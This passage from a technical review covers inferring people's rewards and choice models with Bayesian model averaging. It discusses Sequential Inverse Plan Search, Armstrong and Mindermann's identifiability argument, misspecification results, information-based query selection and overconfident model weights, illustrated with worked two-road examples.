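Sequential Monte Carlo is the natural option for a person who replans along the way, because the analyst has to consider many possible plans as well as many possible rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used it to infer the goals of the boundedly rational planners that they modelled. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a population of hypotheses called particles, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It then repeats these steps:

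1. Extend a particle's plan if the person has reached the end of it or has ended up somewhere the plan didn't anticipate.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability it gave to the latest observation.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, replace the population with copies drawn in proportion to weight.
4. Change some goals and plans at random, so that a goal can return if it becomes plausible again.

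The algorithm plans only as far as the observations require, whereas a standard Bayesian approach first computes a complete policy for every goal. In a maze with keys, doors and gems, the standard approach took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 seconds for the new algorithm. Some of this difference arose because the standard approach's planning procedure failed to converge even after a long run. In a small taxi problem with 125 states, the standard approach was faster, taking 0.16 seconds compared with 2.55 for the new algorithm.

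Ten particles per goal were enough when the assumed planner matched the real one. With matching planners, the algorithm ranked the correct goal first 73% of the time three-quarters of the way through a maze episode. This fell to 58% when the data came from Boltzmann agents. With five human participants, the algorithm ranked the correct goal first 73% to 79% of the time at the same point across two tasks.

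The algorithm assumes one type of planner throughout, so it does not compute weights for choice models. An analyst could run it once for each model and estimate that model's evidence from the average particle weights at each step. Giving every particle a model label and running the algorithm once takes less computation. With so few particles, however, the third step could remove every particle with a given label, leaving that model with a weight of zero. The fourth step would then have to propose new labels as well as new goals and plans.

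### When the alternatives are only a sample

All of these methods assume that the analyst can calculate the likelihood. For a trajectory-level model of continuous movement, the analyst has only a sample of the possible trajectories, so the calculated likelihood depends on which trajectories the sample contains.

Suppose a demonstration has a reward 5 higher than an ordinary trajectory, and 1% of all trajectories are as good as the demonstration. A sample of 100 alternatives has a 37% chance of containing none of these and an 18% chance of containing two. With β = 1, the Boltzmann probability of the demonstration is 0.60 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, a difference of 0.8 nats. For 12 equally good demonstrations compared with the same sample, the difference is 9 nats, almost four times the evidence from the LESS user study.

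In their robot-arm experiment, Bobu and colleagues measured how much such samples affect the posterior. For each participant's demonstration, they drew ten sets of alternatives at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories. They computed for each set a posterior over a grid of rewards, then added up the KL divergences between all pairs of the ten posteriors. A total of zero would mean the choice of sample made no difference.

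LESS was also more consistent than Boltzmann on a task in which people had to keep the mug close to the table. In one comparison from that task, with two sets of 100 alternatives, the same reward was most likely under both models each time, but its probability varied more under Boltzmann. On a third task, keeping the mug away from the participant's body, LESS's advantage was significant only with 1,000 alternatives.

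Bobu and colleagues measured how stable the posteriors were but did not compute the evidence, which could vary even when the posterior is stable. For example, if changing the sample halves the likelihood of a demonstration under every reward, the evidence also halves but the posterior stays the same. Some of this error cancels when LESS and Boltzmann are compared using the same sample, but none cancels when either is compared with an action-level model, which needs no sample of trajectories.

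The sample size also affects that comparison. If all trajectories are equally good, a demonstration has a probability of 1/101 among 100 alternatives and 1/1,001 among 1,000. The larger sample therefore lowers the log evidence by 2.3 nats per demonstration, even though nothing about the person has changed. To compare the models fairly, the analyst can restrict them all to the same finite set of trajectories and rescale each model's probabilities to sum to 1 over that set. Repeating the calculation with several sets shows how much the weights depend on the sample.

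### Inferring the reward and the type of agent together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman published an example of the whole calculation in 2016. Each agent walks around a small grid with donut stores, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. The unknowns are the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its type, its discount rate k and its noise parameter α. The procedure evaluates every combination of these unknowns over a grid of values.

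An agent can be one of three types. The first doesn't discount future rewards. The other two, Naive and Sophisticated, use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), so a donut becomes especially tempting when it is close. A Naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and gives in. A Sophisticated agent knows that it would give in and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

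The type of agent serves as the model label M. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote their agents as probabilistic programs, which combine ordinary code with random choices. Reichelt and colleagues show that when such a program branches at random into versions with different unknowns, its posterior is a Bayesian model average over the branches, whether or not the programmer intended this. The probability of taking a branch is that model's prior, and the branch's total weight is proportional to the prior times the evidence.

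In the main example, an agent makes three trips, eating at a donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The joint inference gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. On the cafe trip, the agent took the longer route. A Sophisticated agent would do this to avoid temptation, while a noisy agent that prefers donuts would do it only by accident.

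The probability of preferring the cafe depends on the prior for noise. It rose above 0.59 as Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices. An analyst who expects noisier choices would get a lower probability from the same three trips.

The Occam factor also affected their results. For single trips, explanations based on false beliefs or a preference for one donut store over the other scored higher than those based on time inconsistency. A Naive agent sets off for the cafe and then gives in only if it values the cafe more than the donuts, but not too much more. Most of the prior on utilities falls outside that narrow range.

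Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but if each person gave one answer, 7 points is the standard error and the 95% margin is about 14. The judges' answers are therefore consistent with an even split. They are also a weak test of accuracy, because the agent was imaginary and had no real preferences to infer.

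## Collecting choices that can tell the models apart

Ten trips in the two-roads example left the Boltzmann model with a weight of 1/3, the one-step model with 2/3, and r = 3 with a probability of 1/3. If the person keeps taking road A 73% of the time, these figures will be the same after 10,000 trips of the same kind. Each new trip is equally probable under the three remaining combinations of model and reward, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all three by the same number.

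The answer therefore depends on the prior. An analyst who starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the Boltzmann model ends up with weights of 0.82 and 0.18, and a probability of 0.09 for r = 3 instead of 0.33. No number of trips will bring this analyst into agreement with one who started from equal odds. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* likewise points out that the relative probability of any two theories with identical predictions never changes.

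### Different explanations of the same choices

Some of this ambiguity exists even when the analyst knows the choice model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar, which applies to a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model. Even unlimited behaviour determines that person's reward only up to potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

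R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state. The person gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. For example, shaping can move a reward of 3 from the end of road B to the start. With no discounting, someone who plans the whole trip values the road equally in both cases.

A one-step person takes road B 27% of the time if the 3 comes at the end and 88% of the time if it comes at the start. Two rewards can therefore be equivalent under one choice model and different under another. The two-roads example avoids this problem only because the analyst knows when r arrives.

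Two explanations of the noise in a person's choices can also be impossible to tell apart. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists often assume a person always picks the best option but knows things the analyst can't see. If the unseen part of the reward has a particular distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a driver takes road A on 73% of trips. The other 27% could be mistakes, or the driver could have had a good reason each time. A system that could override the driver should do so only if they were mistakes, but a record of the roads taken fits both explanations equally well.

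### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the ambiguity is far worse when the analyst doesn't know how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner plays the same role as a choice model. The analyst observes only the resulting policy, p(R).

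They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. The one-step model is a mild version of such a planner, since it predicts the same trips for every value of r. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can ignore the reward in all of them.

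Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the system adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function.

A natural response is to give simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue that this doesn't help:

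1. Anyone with a planner and reward that fit the behaviour can compute the policy by applying one to the other. Describing the pair therefore takes at least about as much information as describing the policy.
2. Some absurd pairs take hardly any more. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
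3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A realistic pair has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is in each situation. This takes information that the policy doesn't contain, so the realistic pair is longer.
5. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

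A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit of length. A realistic pair that is 10 bits longer than an absurd one therefore starts out about 1,000 times less probable, and observing behaviour can't change that ratio because both pairs predict the same choices.

Step 4 is the least secure. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with indirect evidence, such as studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. However, the sign reversal in step 5 doesn't depend on step 4 and would by itself defeat a simplicity prior.

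The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the realistic pair has a one-character name. This doesn't seem to weaken the argument much, because designing that language would require already knowing the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of simplicity that count running time, and find that absurd pairs still do well.

### Assumptions that could settle the question

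Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring rewards requires normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. In model averaging, the analyst makes such assumptions by choosing the candidate models and their prior probabilities.

Adding a perverse model to the two-roads example shows how much the choice of candidates matters. Under this model, people favour the worse option as strongly as Boltzmann people favour the better one. If r = 3, a perverse person takes road A 88% of the time, and the ten trips have a probability of 0.0051, almost as high as the 0.0059 for each of the three surviving combinations. With equal priors on the three models, the probability of r = 3 rises from 0.33 to 0.48.

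Hardly anyone would object to leaving the perverse model out. The main reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that, although their theorems allow any planner, an analyst can restrict the candidates to a few that make psychological sense. This rules out the absurd pairs, but it doesn't help with the choice between the Boltzmann and one-step models, since both are plausible descriptions of a real person.

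Another reply is to observe the person in tasks where the analyst already knows the reward. Choices in those tasks provide evidence about the planner alone, which helps the analyst interpret behaviour in other tasks. This approach also needs two normative assumptions, that the person really wants the supposedly known reward, such as a cash payment, and that they use the same planner in both kinds of task. Without the second assumption, the planner could be sensible in the tasks with known rewards and perverse in all the others.

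An analyst could also fit a flexible choice model to such tasks instead of picking one from a list. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the choice model and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think that the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. Either motive would explain the call, but an observer who could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face would know which she had. The observer would still have to interpret her thought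 process correctly, which is difficult. For real people, the closest substitutes are measurements such as response times, which Xing found informative about the size of reward differences.

### Which errors a reward inference can tolerate

An analyst who accepts a restricted set of models still needs to know which errors matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes a system that has unlimited data but assumes a different choice model from the one the person follows. The inferred reward succeeds if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

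| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann, action-level | Any, as long as the best actions are the most frequent | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The results for the Boltzmann model also assume that the person takes every action at least occasionally. A wrong β does little harm by these standards because it multiplies every inferred difference in value by the same factor.

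None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error in either can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. The distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one.

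A reward function can contain large amounts that almost cancel, so a small error in one of them can change which option is best. Suppose a person can either pay 90 now to get 100 one step later, or take 0.5 now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the investment is worth 0, so a Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes the 0.5 62% of the time. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.91, and knows about the 100 but not the 90, will infer that the investment costs 91. If the system also uses 0.91 when it acts for the person, it will value the investment at 0 and turn it down. With the correct cost and the same discount factor, the investment would be worth 1, and the system should accept it.

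This result is less of a problem for many applications, because no such cancellation can occur if θ contains only a few rewards of moderate size. On road B, for example, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 raises the present value of a reward of 3 only from 2.70 to 2.73. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but point out that the true reward has to be among those that remain.

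Large payments also make the discount factor easier to measure. If the analyst knows all the amounts in the investment example, a factor of 0.9 predicts that the person takes the 0.5 62% of the time, while a factor of 0.91 predicts 38%. About 25 such choices would typically give a Bayes factor of around 20.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous choice model is safe against arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. For example, a Boltzmann driver who prefers road A by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, while one who prefers road B by 0.01 takes road A 49.75% of the time. The two drivers rank the roads in opposite orders, so their rewards are as far apart as possible on this distance scale, but hardly any data set could distinguish them. Confusing them again matters little in practice, because choosing the wrong road loses only 0.01 in reward.

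These results suggest that averaging over several Boltzmann models with different values of β adds little if the system only needs to rank policies, although β still matters when the system has to compare an inferred reward with a known amount of money. Models with a different discount factor, a shorter horizon or false beliefs about the environment are more useful to add, because ignoring any of these can lead to the wrong policy however much data the system has.

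### Probe tasks with known rewards

To tell the models apart in the two-roads example, the analyst needs a task where looking ahead changes the choice and the rewards are already known. Suppose the person chooses between two roads that give no reward now, one of which gives a reward of 2 later. The Boltzmann model predicts that they take the better road 88% of the time. The one-step model predicts 50%, because both roads look the same one step ahead.

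If the person takes the better road on 9 of 10 probe trips, the Bayes factor in favour of the Boltzmann model is

(0.881⁹ × 0.119) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 39.

The weights change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 0.95 and 0.05, and the probability of r = 3 falls from 0.33 to about 0.02. The probe trips change the estimate of r, even though they contain no information about road B itself, because they show that the person would probably have taken road B if it had been worth 3.

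If the person instead takes the better road on only 5 of the 10 probe trips, the Bayes factor is about 77 in favour of the one-step model. The probability of r = 3 then rises to 0.50, its prior probability. The probe trips show that the original trips were uninformative about r, and the analyst will have to learn about it in some other way.

These calculations assume that the person chooses in the same way in both tasks. Suppose instead that one in ten people of each type uses the other model in the probe task. The Bayes factor from 9 better choices in 10 then falls from 39 to 7.3, and the probability of r = 3 is 0.11 rather than 0.02. Even an unlimited number of probe trips can't raise the Bayes factor above 9, because the person may have used a different model in the original task. At that limit the probability of r = 3 is 0.09, the same as for the analyst who started with prior odds of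 9 to 1.

People probably don't choose in the same way everywhere. How far ahead they plan varies with time pressure and from one state to the next, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording a question can change which model fits the answers. The probe above also differs from the original task because neither road offers an immediate reward. Someone who plans carefully in the probe might still take an immediate reward when there is one.

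A probe that offers 1 now on one road or a known 3 later on the other would be closer to the original choice and would separate the models better. The Boltzmann model predicts that the person takes the later reward 88% of the time, and the one-step model predicts 27%. If the person takes the later reward on 9 of 10 trips, the Bayes factor for the Boltzmann model is about 7,000.

### Choosing the next query

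A system that can ask questions or set tasks needs a way to decide which would be most useful. The usual rule is to pick the query whose answer provides the most information, on average, about whatever the system wants to learn. For a query Q with answer q, the expected information about the reward is

I(θ; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_θ[H(q | Q, θ)].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer. For a question with two answers, it ranges from 0 nats when the system assigns all probability to one answer to 0.69 nats when it assigns them equal probability. The best query has an answer the system can't predict now but could predict given θ. Replacing θ with the model label M gives the expected information about the choice model, and replacing it with the pair (θ, M) gives the expected information about both together.

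With an averaged posterior, the system can estimate all three quantities in four steps:

1. Draw many pairs (θ, M) from the averaged posterior.
2. For each possible query, calculate the probability of each answer under every pair.
3. Average these probabilities over all pairs and compute the entropy of the result. This is H(q | Q).
4. Subtract the entropy that would remain if the system knew the pair, the model or the reward, depending on which one it wants to learn about.

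If the goal is to learn about the reward, step 4 has to average the predictions of all the models for each θ, with weights proportional to p(M) p(D | θ, M). These weights can therefore differ from one value of θ to the next.

The table applies this rule to the two-roads example after the original ten trips, with model weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The last query offers the person whatever is at the end of road B, without the wait.

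| Query | Information about model and reward together | About the model | About r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing now on either road, a known 2 later on one | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.017 |
| 1 now, or a known 3 later | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.043 |
| 1 now, or road B's reward now | 0.182 | 0.043 | 0.182 |

The last two queries provide the same amount of information in total, so a system that maximises information about the model and reward together ranks them equally. But one provides four times as much information about the model as the other, and a quarter as much about r. If the system only has to decide whether to send the person down road B, it should offer them road B's reward immediately. The Boltzmann and one-step models then make the same prediction for any given r, so the system can learn about r without knowing which model is right.

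Learning about the model first makes more sense if the system has to infer many rewards from similar behaviour. If a driver's record covers 100 roads with delayed rewards, finding out whether the driver looks ahead helps interpret all of it, whereas an immediate offer reveals the reward of only one road. The rule misses this benefit if θ contains only the reward for the next decision. Immediate offers may also be impossible, for instance when the reward is good health in old age.

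A system that considers only one choice model can stop asking questions too soon. After the original ten trips, r = 3 has a probability of 5 in a million under the Boltzmann model alone. The remaining uncertainty about r is about 0.00007 nats, and no query can be expected to provide more information than that. A system that assumes the Boltzmann model would therefore assign almost no value to any question about road B, including the immediate offer that could reveal its mistake.

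### Recent active preference learning

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address a related problem in robotics. A person demonstrating a task may focus on some features and neglect others. For instance, they may keep a robot arm's coffee cup away from a laptop but not think about how close it comes to a bystander. If the robot treats the person as equally careful about every feature, it starts with false beliefs about the neglected ones and wastes its first questions correcting them.

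Their method first sorts the features into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant ones. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect the neglected features and a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task. The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It is now most uncertain about the neglected features, so the expected-information rule leads it to choose pairs of trajectories that ask the person about them. The robot also explains which features it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on them.

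In simulations with a seven-jointed arm and ten initial demonstrations, the revised prior improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated people focused on exactly the features the robot asked about, so these experiments could not test whether real people would do the same. Merker and colleagues also ran a user study, in which the revised prior and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward and worked better together than separately.

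The robot in this method is uncertain only about the reward. Its choice model is a version of the Boltzmann model in which each feature has its own rationality coefficient, and the robot fixes these coefficients before asking each question. After an explanation, it sets the coefficients of all other features to zero, which assumes that the person ignores them.

This assumption could cause serious errors. Suppose trajectory X is better than Y by 1 on the neglected feature but worse by 2 on a feature that the person demonstrated well. Someone who follows the instruction prefers X 73% of the time. Someone who considers everything prefers it only 27% of the time, and the robot would then infer that X is worse by 1 on the neglected feature when it is actually better by 1.

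The robot could avoid this error by asking the person to compare trajectories that differ only in the neglected feature, since the person would then give the same answer whether or not they followed the instruction. Or it could treat "follows the instruction" and "considers everything" as two candidate models and average over them. The person's choice between X and Y would then help the robot tell which model is right, provided it already knew the weights of both features.

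## Reading the weights when every candidate is wrong

Most of the worked examples so far have included the model that the person follows. In that case, the weight of the true model approaches 1 as choices accumulate, unless another candidate makes exactly the same predictions. If two candidates both contain the true process, the weight shifts slowly to the one with fewer parameters. For example, if β is 1, then each time the data grow tenfold, a model that fixes β at 1 gains only about 1.2 nats over one that leaves β free.

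Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, point out that this result applies only when the true model is among the candidates, and that real data analysis usually compares models that are all wrong. The weights still tend to settle on one model, and can do so quickly. That model is the candidate that best predicts the collected choices, but it may not be the one that gives the right reward.

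### What the weights measure

The KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions are from the true process. For one kind of choice it is

D(M) = Σ_c P*(c) ln[P*(c) / P_M(c)]

where P*(c) is the true probability that the person picks option c and P_M(c) is the probability under model M, with M's parameters set to their best-fitting values. If the data contain several kinds of choice, D(M) is the average over them, in the proportions in which they occur. It is zero for a model that predicts every choice with exactly the right probability and positive for any other.

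Over n choices, the log Bayes factor for model 1 against model 2 grows roughly as

n × [D(M₂) − D(M₁)].

The better model's log-likelihood lead therefore grows linearly with the number of choices, and the worse model's weight shrinks exponentially. A difference of 0.01 nats per choice is barely noticeable in predictive accuracy, but it adds up to 1 nat after 100 choices, 10 nats after 1,000 (odds of 22,000 to 1) and 100 nats after 10,000.

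*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews results showing that, within a single wrong model, the posterior likewise concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence. The posterior's spread no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one data set to another, so a 95% interval may not contain even that best-fitting value 95% of the time. Collecting more data generally doesn't fix this mismatch.

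Suppose a driver picks a road each morning and takes the same road home, and an analyst counts these as two separate choices. A hundred trips then contain only 50 decisions, so the posterior is too narrow by a factor of √2, and a nominal 95% interval covers the best-fitting value about 83% of the time. Counting every decision twice also squares the Bayes factor between any two models, so odds of 90 to 1 become about 8,000 to 1.

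### Two models that are equally wrong

If D(M₁) and D(M₂) are equal, the linear term disappears and only random variation remains. Yang and Zhu illustrate this with a fair coin. The first model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.6, so both are wrong by the same amount. Each head moves the log Bayes factor by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats, towards the second model, and each tail moves it back by as much.

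The log Bayes factor is therefore a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 1,000 tosses its standard deviation is 12.8 nats. Moderate weights become rare, because a lead of 4.6 nats is enough to give one model a weight of 0.99. Yang and Zhu calculate that the weight lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of data sets of 1,000 tosses, 9% of those with 10,000, and under 1% of those with a million. With unlimited data, one model gets all the weight, and each model is equally likely to be the one that does.

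We can turn the coin example into a reward-learning problem by replacing the coin with a driver who has no preference between two roads. With β = 1, the first model implies that road A's reward is 0.41 lower than road B's, and the second implies that it is 0.41 higher. A system with only these two candidates would almost certainly end up assigning a probability near 1 to a preference that the driver doesn't have.

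Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem until there is a lot of data. Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". In one example, they change the first model's probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.42, which makes it slightly less wrong than the second. Its weight eventually approaches 1, but after 1,000 tosses the worse model still has a weight above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. That share stays above 1% until the number of tosses passes 11,611.

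The length of this period depends on the better model's average gain per choice, Δ, and the standard deviation of that gain from one choice to the next, s. After n choices, the lead has mean nΔ and standard deviation s√n, so the mean is more than two standard deviations above zero only when n exceeds (2s/Δ)². For the coin with 0.42 and 0.6, Δ is 0.0074 nats and s is 0.36, which gives about 9,600 tosses. Few reward-learning studies collect that many choices from one person.

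Two wrong models behave like this only if their best-fitting versions make different predictions. Another of Yang and Zhu's examples compares a model in which a balance reads too low by an unknown amount with one in which it reads too high. The balance is in fact accurate, so both models fit best when the error is close to zero, where they make the same predictions. The weights then vary from one data set to the next without going to 0 or 1. Yang and Zhu consider this relatively harmless, because an analyst who looks at the estimated errors will see that both models lead to the same conclusion. In reward learning, the analyst would have to check θ separately, since models that make the same predictions can still imply different rewards.

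Yang and Zhu tried to explain a problem in evolutionary biology that closely resembles reward learning. To infer from DNA how species are related, biologists need a model of how sequences change, which is always a simplification. The family tree corresponds to the reward, and the model of DNA change corresponds to the choice model. In one simulation, the true tree was among the candidates but the model of DNA change was wrong. With sequences of 10,000 sites, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1% in a quarter of the data sets, and gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in a sixth of the data sets.

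Yang and Zhu's theory assumes that observations are independent, but repeated choices by one person often aren't. Dependence like that in the commuting driver example would make the weights more extreme.

### When the lead depends on the sample

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same problem in published research. They recomputed the weights on bootstrap data sets, which are made by drawing from the original data with replacement.

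Oelrich and colleagues first examined a model of the American economy by Smets and Wouters that policymakers often use as a starting point. The original study compared a base version with eight variants, and one variant received a weight of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 bootstrap data sets. In 35% of them, one model received a weight above 0.99, but that model varied among five different ones. They also note that Smets and Wouters kept using the base version, despite its weight of 0.01.

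The second case used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech to infer which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The published analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the participants, some of the data sets gave equally conclusive support to a different region. Few of the data sets gave weak or inconclusive results.

The bootstrap shows that these conclusions were fragile, though not that they were wrong. To find out what causes the fragility, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for two linear regression models with the same assumed noise:

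Var = (σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here σ*² is the true variance of the noise and σ² is the variance both models assume. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ hold the best predictions each model can make, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The log Bayes factor therefore varies most from sample to sample when the models make very different predictions, are flexible in different ways, or underestimate the noise.

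For example, suppose there are 100 observations and the models' predictions differ by half a standard deviation on each. If the assumed noise is right, the first term is 25, which gives a standard deviation of 5 nats, or a factor of about 150 in the odds. If the true noise variance is twice what the models assume, the standard deviation rises to about 7 nats.

This is a problem for reward learning, because a set of choice models is most informative when its members disagree, and Oelrich and colleagues expect overconfidence in sets of a few sharply different models. They give this as a reason to prefer continuous families, in which every model has close neighbours. Abels and colleagues connect the Boltzmann and one-step models in this way, using a parameter ω under which a person plans one step ahead on some fraction of decisions.

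The formula applies to regression, but the same calculation can be done for the LESS user study. Suppose the true share of people who take the left-hand route is the observed 41%. LESS then gains an average of 0.065 nats per person over the trajectory-level Boltzmann model, with a standard deviation of 0.54. Over 37 people, the average gain is 2.4 nats with a standard deviation of 3.3. A gain of 2.4 nats corresponds to the Bayes factor of 11 calculated earlier. About one in five repeats of the study would favour the Boltzmann model.

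### A large lead with a poor fit

A larger study would settle which of the two models is closer to the truth. Suppose Bobu and colleagues had shown the three similar routes to 370 people instead of 37, and the same proportions had chosen each side, with 150 going left and 220 going right. If we take the control group's 47.5% as exact, the log Bayes factor would be ten times as large, at about 24 nats. The odds in favour of LESS would then be more than 10 billion to 1, and its weight would be almost exactly 1.

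But LESS predicts that 47.5% of people go left, or 176 out of 370. The observed 150 is 2.7 standard deviations (of 9.6 people each) below the prediction, and a goodness-of-fit test rejects LESS with p = 0.007. With the real study's 37 people, the same test gave p = 0.4. The tenfold increase in data makes LESS look almost certain compared with Boltzmann, but it also provides good evidence that LESS is false.

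The rejection is less clear if we allow for sampling error in the control group. If 190 of 400 people in that group went left, the p-value rises to about 0.05 and the Bayes factor falls to about 700,000. The gap between the two kinds of evidence remains, because the Bayes factor depends only on the difference between the two models' KL divergences, which at the observed proportions are 0.010 nats per person for LESS and 0.074 for Boltzmann. Adding 1 nat to both would not change the weights.

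For this reason, Yang and Zhu recommend checking each model's general adequacy by comparing the data with the fitted model's predictions. This check would stop an analyst from taking LESS as the literal truth. The next example is more serious, because the winning model passes the check but the reward it infers is still wrong.

### When the best predictor gives the wrong reward

Return to the two roads, where road A gives 1 now and road B gives r later, with r equal to 0 or 3. Suppose that r is really 3, and that the driver looks only one step ahead and chooses with Boltzmann noise at β = 1. The analyst has two candidates, each of them half right:

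- The Boltzmann model has the right noise, with β = 1, but assumes full foresight.
- The one-step fixed-error model has the right foresight, but assumes that the driver makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the stakes.

To learn how the driver makes decisions, the analyst first collects 100 choices in which all the rewards are known and immediate. One option is better by 0.5 in half of them and by 3 in the other half. The fixed-error model fits these choices best when its error rate is 21%. The first two rows of the table show the predictions for these choices, and the rest show what happens when rewards are delayed.

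| Choice | Chance of | The driver | Boltzmann, full foresight | One step, fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards that differ by 0.5 | the better option | 62% | 62% | 79% |
| Immediate rewards that differ by 3 | the better option | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| The two roads | road A | 73% | 73% if r = 0, 12% if r = 3 | 79% |
| Nothing now on either road, a known 2 later on one | the better road | 50% | 88% | 50% |
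| 1 now, or a known 3 later | the later reward | 27% | 88% | 21% |

The Boltzmann model is exactly right on the immediate choices, because foresight makes no difference to them. The fixed-error model loses an average of 0.09 nats per choice, so after 100 choices the Boltzmann model leads by 9 nats, or roughly 8,000 to 1. The standard deviation of the lead is 3.8 nats, so the Boltzmann model would be ahead in nearly every repeat, unlike in the coin example, where the lead drifted at random.

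The analyst now uses the ten original trips, 8 of them on road A. Under the Boltzmann model, r = 0 predicts road A 73% of the time, which is the driver's true rate. The false reward compensates for the false assumption about foresight, so the model fits no worse. Its posterior probability for r = 3 is still 5 in a million.

The ten trips favour the fixed-error model by a factor of 2.3, because half of the Boltzmann model's prior was on r = 3, but this is far too little to offset the 8,000 to 1 in favour of the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model ends with a weight of 0.9997, and the averaged probability of r = 3 is about 1 in 7,000. Without the 100 immediate choices, that probability would be 0.35. Those choices were accurate, relevant to the driver's psychology and free of any uncertainty about rewards, yet including them changed a reasonable answer into one that was confident and wrong.

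This happens because each candidate pairs an assumption about noise with an assumption about foresight, and Bayes' rule can only weight the pair. The immediate choices were evidence about noise alone, but they also changed the weights on the foresight assumptions, which determine what we infer about r from the ten trips.

No test of fit on these data would uncover the error, because the Boltzmann model predicts the right frequencies for both kinds of immediate choice and for the two roads. More data of the same kinds would only strengthen the support for that model.

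Nine or ten choices between 1 now and a known 3 later would typically cancel the Boltzmann model's lead from the 100 immediate choices, because it loses about 1 nat to the fixed-error model on each one. Which model has the smallest KL divergence therefore depends on the mix of choices that the analyst happens to collect. The Boltzmann model wins in the long run if fewer than about 1 in 12 of the known-reward choices involve this delay, and loses if more do. Ordinary records of behaviour may well contain too few of these delayed-reward choices, since every choice contains some noise but only a few depend on consequences far ahead.

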